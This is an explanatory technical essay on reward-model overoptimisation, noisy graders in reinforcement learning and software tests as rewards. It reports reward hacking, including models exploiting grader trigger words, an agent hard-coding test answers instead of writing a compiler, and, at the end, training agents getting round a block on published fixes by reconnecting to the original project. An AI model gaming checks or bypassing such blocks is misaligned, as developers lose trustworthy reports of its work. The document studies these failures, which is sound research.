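A metric's errors may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Financial returns behave like this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where a developer keeps only replies that score above some threshold. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values have a much lighter one, a very high score nearly always comes from one enormous error, and good replies are hardly more likely than others to get one. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the replies above it returns to the average for all replies.

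True quality therefore rises at first and then falls back to where it started. It can't fall below its starting point as long as the error is independent of true quality, because a better reply is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* law, under which extra optimisation is useless, from a *strong* law, under which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which law applies.

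Errors with light tails can also make true quality fall if their size depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for any reply more than 1 above or below the average. For the ordinary replies in between, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Replies that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but replies that score above 3 average 0.34, because nearly all of them are ordinary replies with large errors. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so a developer who checked the score for bias would find none.

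(Kwa and colleagues write that the average goes to 0 in the limit. It actually turns upward again and approaches 1, since the better ordinary replies need less error to reach a given score. The fall from 0.74 to 0.34 is real all the same.)

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores were roughly normal. A search for token strings with unusually high scores found only strings with modest scores, which the chatbot would almost never have written. This suggests that the observed falls in true quality come from errors that depend on quality, though a better search might find worse cases. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can't produce heavy-tailed scores, though it can still make random mistakes.

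Putting limits on a reward has its own drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developer puts limits on the reward for each trade, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the rise and fall in true quality with real people would take an enormous number of judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

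They optimised the proxy score using *best-of-n* sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of replies. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score from its starting level. The curves that fitted best were

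best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly its curve bends down.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. The constants in this example are made up.

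| | Best-of-*n*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | *a*/(2*b*) = 2.5 | exp(*a*/*b* − 1) = 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | *a*²/(4*b*) = 1.25 | *b* × *d* = 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

With these constants, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies. It falls only to 1.16 at 60,000 replies, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. A developer who uses best-of-*n* will therefore usually waste computing time before doing much harm. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In the experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

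Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

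Independent normal noise can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, which occurs as the policy changes and writes replies unlike those the proxy learned from. They think regressional error explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score even at the start.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, the one that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 beat the sponge's. One prompt is weak evidence about the average, but the pothole's score is a reminder that the gold model isn't a person. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, not any gap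 between the gold model and what people want.

Developers can fight the downward bend by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

*k* × (*d*/*k*) × (*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

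In the example above, the formula predicts that four stages would add about 2.5 to the peak of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Such predictions can't hold for very large *k*, because the formula fails at short distances.

True quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons. They trained policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL limit was loose, policies often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a formula of the best-of-*n* type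 fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

### How much the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling. In their model there is a large pool of possible replies whose true values are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Each reply has a probability *p* of being relevant to a given prompt. The developer has *M* comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most *K* from a starting policy that picks replies without regard to their value. Then

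true gain ≤ *s* × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The ceiling is the lower of two limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the data.

The KL limit comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity *f*, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of *e*ᶠ under the old policy. Let *f* be *t* times the amount by which a reply's true value exceeds the average. For normal true values, the logarithm is at most *t*²*s*²/2. So *t* × gain ≤ *K* + *t*²*s*²/2, and dividing by *t* gives

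gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *ts*²/2

This holds for every positive *t*, and the right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2*K*). This limit applies even to a policy optimised directly on the true values.

The data limit comes from the number of relevant replies in the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, of which on average at most 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other replies, so choosing one of them gives an average result. A policy can therefore do no better than find the best of about 2*pM* replies, and the expected maximum of *N* independent normal values is at most *s*√(2 log *N*).

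That maximum grows very slowly. If *p* is 0.01 and the KL limit is loose enough not to matter, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the maximum only from about 3.26*s* to 4.45*s*, and doubling it from 3.26*s* would take about 82 billion comparisons.

The formula also gives a rough guide to how far to let the policy move. Raising the KL divergence above log(1 + 2*pM*) does not raise the ceiling. With *p* = 0.01, that threshold is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. The gain may stop well before then. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, but only as the amount of data grows without limit. With the same *p* and a million comparisons, their formula for the achievable gain gives about 2.3*s*, roughly half the ceiling. The theorem does not imply that quality falls after the peak, because a ceiling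 only limits how good the result can be.

The most important assumption is that the values of different replies are independent, so the developer learns nothing about any other answer from finding that one polite, accurate answer beats a rude one. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from one reply to another, so a real comparison can be much more informative than one in this model. The theorem also assumes that the developer picks all the pairs before seeing any results. Because of these assumptions, figures such as 3.26*s* are not forecasts for any actual system, though the slow growth might carry over.

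Aouad and colleagues' experiments suggest that the highest true quality reached by optimising a proxy grows slowly with *M*, the number of comparisons used to train it. Their gold model, which stood in for true quality, had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. Growth was also slow when about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model, and when replies were reweighted by proxy score instead of selected by best-of-*n*.

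However, a curve based on plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did. The logarithm only doubles between 600 and 300,000, so the two curves are nearly indistinguishable over that range. The experiments are good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weak evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, and they found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

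### KL penalties and early stopping

A developer who can't see the true score needs some other way to stop near the peak. The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The policy moved along the same gold-score curve and settled at an earlier point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

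With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty might not protect the policy at all, because a rare reply hardly affects the KL divergence, however high its score. Suppose the probability of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so that one reply in 10¹⁸ has an error of more than a million. If a policy raises the share of such replies to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average score goes up by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors some policies get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement, but they do not prove that training would find such a policy.

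In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why true reward rises and then falls, and to work out when to stop training. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, true reward rises at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it, which can lower true reward.

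In a simplified version with two dimensions, a reply has one page to fill, with a share *x* of useful content and a share *y* of confident-sounding polish. The true reward is *x*, but the proxy is *x* + 2*y*, and the angle between the two directions is about 63°. Starting from a blank page, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two parts polish for each part content. The page is full when the true reward is 1/3 and the proxy is 1.67. After that, the proxy can only rise if polish replaces content, until the page is all polish, the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.

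Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid the fall by tracking how much proxy reward each unit of movement adds. Training should stop when that rate drops below the length of the proxy's vector times the sine of the largest angle the developer thinks possible. In the example, the proxy's length is √5, so the threshold for an angle of 63° is 2. The rate is 2.24 until the page is full and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops then. The true reward at that point is 1/3, whereas a page full of useful content would have had a true reward of 1.

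The experiments used small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, a figure that depends on how the proxies were generated. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. Nobody can list every state and action of a language model, so the rule can't be applied to one directly. In practice, developers would have to compare saved versions of the policy on a more trustworthy measure, such as people's judgments.

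### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A developer might hope to avoid all this by finding a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. They prove that, if the policy may be any rule for choosing actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which give every policy the same reward, and ones that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (This assumes that the true reward itself is not trivial.)

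The simplest version of the proof compares other policies with mixtures of the best and worst ones. An unhackable proxy and the true reward must share a best policy and a worst one. A developer can create a policy of any value in between by using the best with some probability and the worst the rest of the time. Suppose another policy is worth as much as using the best 60% of the time by the proxy, but only 40% of the time by the true reward. Switching to it from a 50% mixture would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. This can't happen with an unhackable proxy, so every policy must be worth as much as the same mixture by both measures, which means that they rank all policies alike.

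The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, no set can score higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This is no longer true if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic 90% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a higher proxy reward of 1 but a lower true reward of 1. Language models choose their words at random, so the theorem's assumption of randomness fits them.

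The same theorem applies even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does help. If a developer is choosing among ten saved versions of a model, there is always a suitable proxy that is neither trivial nor identical to true quality in its ranking, though the theorem doesn't help the developer find it.

Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, however small the difference in true reward and even if training would never produce those policies. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states. The result rules out a guarantee that holds across all possible policies, but it doesn't show how often a reasonable proxy fails or how much damage it does.

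*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. By that standard, a policy whose true reward has peaked and then fallen hasn't failed if it is still better than it was before training. In the worked example for best-of-*n*, choosing from 60,000 replies goes well past the peak, but the gold score is still 1.16 above its starting level.

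## How much random error in the grader can learning survive?

A pass/fail grader errs when it passes a wrong answer (a false positive) or fails a correct one (a false negative). Neither type of error is rare. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and passed no wrong ones. A language model used for the same task failed 16.2% of the correct answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones.

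The effect of grader errors on training depends on whether they are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can influence random ones only by getting the answer right.

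### What random errors do to the reward

Let *f* be the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer, *m* the probability that it fails a correct one, and *s* the policy's true success rate. A rollout passes if it is correct and the grader doesn't miss it, or if it is wrong and the grader lets it through. So

expected reward = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*s*

With *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.3, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.6*s*. A policy that solves 20% of tasks averages 0.22, and one that solves 50% averages 0.40. The better policy is still ahead, but by 18 points instead of 30.

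The ranking of policies stays correct as long as *f* + *m* is below 1. At exactly 1, every policy has the same expected reward. Above 1, worse policies score higher, so training favors them. The factor 1 − *f* − *m*, known as Youden's index, is 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the language model. By this measure, both are well above 0, the point where the ranking is lost.

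GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant *f*. If the errors simply multiplied every reward by 0.6, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that too. But the rewards are still 0s and 1s, and they now depend less on correctness. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the result for a large group. If a share *q* of rollouts pass, then

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong ones = (1 − *f* − *m*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

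In the example, at a success rate of 50%, the difference falls from 2 to 1.22, close to the factor of 0.6. At a success rate of 5%, it falls from 4.59 to 1.78, a factor of 0.39. (In groups of eight the factor is about 0.55, because many groups have no passes with an accurate grader.) The reduction is greater on hard tasks because false positives outnumber the few correct rollouts that pass. Of every 1,000 rollouts at a 5% success rate, 130 pass, and 95 of those are wrong. The signal still favors correct rollouts on average, but nearly three quarters of the rollouts it reinforces are wrong.

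### Experiments with injected noise

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. They flipped test results at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate *f* | False-negative rate *m* | 1 − *f* − *m* | Problems solved after training |
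|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues argue that when the formula's value is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, so more computing can make up for a poor grader. Their runs are consistent with this but can't establish it, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

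In the two rows with a factor of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but under that formula the grader with only false positives should do better. The signal early in training explains the result better. With a 13% success rate and groups of eight, the difference in average advantage is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

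Other experiments found a similar tolerance. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the rewards of whole groups at random. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the noise-free score at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The experiment used 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

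Errors did more damage when they hit rollouts separately than when they hit whole groups. With no noise, the best score was 0.900. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when the grades of whole groups were flipped, 0.864 when those of single rollouts were flipped and 0.854 when single test results were flipped. One reason is that flipping a whole group of correct rollouts leaves their rewards equal, so the advantages stay at zero. Flipping rollouts separately at this rate gives a group of eight correct rollouts a mixture of passes and failures 57% of the time, and GRPO then penalizes the correct answers marked as failures. Similarly, on tasks that the policy never solves, GRPO reinforces wrong answers marked as passes.

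### Results that contradict the derivation

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty, random noise lowers the final level as well as the speed. Training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and noise weakens only the reward. If β is the strength of the penalty and *s*₀ the starting success rate, the policy settles where

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀) × exp((1 − *f* − *m*) / (β√(*q*(1 − *q*))))

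Starting from 20% with β = 1, the success rate settles at 68% with a perfect grader and 46% with a grader that has *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.3. With β = 0.1, it settles above 99.9% with either grader. The theorem is therefore correct, but a weak penalty can't by itself explain a large drop in the success rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and no clipping, and that restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. A developer who knows *f* and *m* can also correct for them by dividing each advantage by an appropriate factor. When El Mansouri and colleagues applied correction to real reward models, using estimated error rates, accuracy on mathematics rose by up to 6.7 points.

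Some models tolerate much less noise than the formula implies. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the formula's factor was still 0.4. When Egashira and colleagues' grader marked half of all correct answers wrong, OLMo3-7B finished at 80.0% instead of 93.5%. They describe random noise as merely delaying training, and the model might have caught up with more steps.

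Wrong answer keys can also make models learn less well. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained with an entirely wrong key did 8–10% worse on mathematics than with a correct one. Human annotators' real mistakes reduced performance by 5–12% on a task of turning questions into database queries. Some researchers had reported that models learn well even when every answer in the key is wrong, but Zhu and Kang rechecked such a key and found that it contained correct answers.

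These errors are not random in the sense the derivation assumes, because on a question with a wrong key, the correct answer always fails and one particular wrong answer always passes. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also mistakes the model tended to make. Gupta and Joshi note that a correction for random noise failed here even with the true error rates. The derivation can't explain why the damage was so small. If *m* is 1 on every question, training should have ruined the model.

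### Random rewards that raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect answer key raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse when trained with the random or incorrect rewards.

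Their explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

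Random rewards are no higher for code on average, so something else must favour it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because it would need a probability of 1.08, while a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and common habits grow. When they switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, and separate runs rose or fell by chance.

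*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. On newly written problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

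Later work has not settled why random rewards can produce gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Test contamination in Qwen can't explain those gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it selects questions for this analysis by assuming that any the model began to answer correctly during training had leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

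The explanations could all be partly true, and they all imply that a rising score need not show that the reward taught the model anything. A developer who tries a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math and gains 20 points on MATH-500 has done no better than random rewards would. The control is to train a second copy with random rewards, and to repeat the comparison on another model family and a newer test. This matters for the whole literature on noisy graders because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The noise experiments above are more convincing than most, because Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both included a setting in which *f* + *m* was 1, and their models learned almost nothing from it.

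### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The derivation treats *f* as fixed, but *f* stays fixed during training only if every kind of wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If the grader always passes one recognisable kind, *f* can rise as the policy learns to produce it, much as a policy can learn to exploit a simulator's mistake.

Egashira and colleagues showed this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an otherwise perfect grader and trained two models for 500 steps with each version of the grader.

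| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

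Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader failed every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to do the math in Chinese. Systematic false positives were much worse. When the word "Certainly" earned a pass, the models put it at the start and otherwise reasoned much as before, but once every answer passed, they had nothing left to learn from. When the word "python" earned a pass, they wrote code-like text and made up the output.

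The damage also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned the sums as well as it would have with a perfect grader. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", its mathematics scores improved.

A trick spreads more easily than a correct solution because it works on every task. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain a phrase that always passes. Then *f* starts at only 0.01, far lower than in most of the random-noise experiments. On a task the policy solves 20% of the time, correct answers outnumber the trick 25 to 1, and GRPO reinforces both equally. But on a task it solves 0.1% of the time, the trick outnumbers correct answers 10 to 1, and the policy can use what it learns there on the easier task too.

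Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers to see which ones cause harm. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" tended to be slightly worse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it left the model repeating its instructions, with only 2% of its answers correct. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model stopped using it during training and got 89% of its answers correct.

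A grader with a lower average error rate can still train a worse model. When the grader passed wrong answers close to the true value on either side, accuracy stalled. When it passed only those on one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

A developer should therefore measure *f* on the policy's own answers throughout training, which requires some access to a more trustworthy grader. Egashira and colleagues also tried using such a grader for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it for half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

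## What does a model learn when software tests decide the reward?

A policy trained on software tests learns to write code that passes them, and that code often works. But tests check only some of what a program should do, and they usually examine only the finished files. So a policy can earn the full reward for code that works only in the tested cases, or for a correct fix that it copied from the internet. The grader makes both errors systematically, so a policy can learn to trigger them.

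### How tests grade a patch

Most tasks of this kind come from merged pull requests, which are changes that someone proposed to an open-source project and its maintainers accepted. As with the date bug in the first section, the policy starts with the code from before the fix, and the grader runs the tests that came with the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes building training tasks this way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve Python projects, according to Epoch AI.

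Maintainers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests fail correct code because they require details that the instructions leave out or contradict. In one task, the instructions showed a line beginning with one space but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests are so weak that a half-finished feature passes. Human reviewers found weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

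The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the others can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. A model can pass a weak test with unfinished work, but to pass a test that checks for an unstated detail, it needs luck or knowledge of the original fix. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), has since appeared.

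Training sets are too large for engineers to check by hand. For one model, the Qwen team made about 800,000 tasks by putting bugs into working code. They later built a judge, a language model that explores each task's files and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Measured against human labels, it was better at judging clarity than whether the tests matched. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved, so a pass rate of zero often means the task is faulty rather than hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

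### A function that passes every test and is still wrong

Suppose a shop needs a function that calculates an order's total. Under the specification, members get 10% off, and shipping costs $5 unless the order comes to at least $50 after the discount. The visible tests are the first three rows below.

| Order | Correct total | Function that checks for $50 before the discount | Function that stores the three test answers |
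|---|---|---|---|
| $40, not a member | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| $40, member | $41 | $41 | $41 |
| $60, not a member | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| $52, member | $51.80 | $46.80 | no answer |

The member's $52 order comes to $46.80 after the discount, which is below the free-shipping threshold, so shipping should be charged. A function that compares the undiscounted $52 with the threshold omits the charge. The visible tests miss this error because the function handles the discount and shipping rules correctly on their own, and no visible test combines them.

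Suppose eight rollouts attempt this task. One writes the correct function, two check the price before the discount, one stores the answers, and four fail a visible test. Four rollouts pass, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.00, even though three of them are wrong. If the grader also ran the fourth test, the correct rollout would get +2.65 and every other one −0.38. Hiding the tests from the policy would prevent it from storing the answers, but the policy could still make the discount mistake and pass.

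*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found both faults in much larger programs. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. Visible tests checked single features, and hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each type of query with separate code that couldn't share information. Another agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

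The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. The run involved no training, but GRPO would have favored the table for the same reason.

More tests sometimes help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 for the database program, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

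### Passing the tests and being worth merging

Code that passes the tests without cheating can also fall short of what a project would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluation group, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

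Maintainers disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the five models' scores averaged 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The opposite error was rarer, as maintainers would have accepted the model's patch for only one of 27 issues where it had failed the tests.

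The models had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually respond to comments, so better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. But training with a reward based only on tests still wouldn't favor a tidy patch over a messy one that also passes. For example, the date function in the first section was supposed to be code that maintainers would keep, but its tests don't check for that.

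### Qwen's training runs with and without a block

A model can also pass the tests by finding a published solution. Every task made from a merged fix has one, which may be in the repository's version history or on the project's website. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents doing this while the Qwen team trained a software engineering model on such tasks. The team had already removed the parts of the version history known to reveal later fixes, but in the later stages of training the agents found other ways to get those fixes, for example by reconnecting to the original project over the network.

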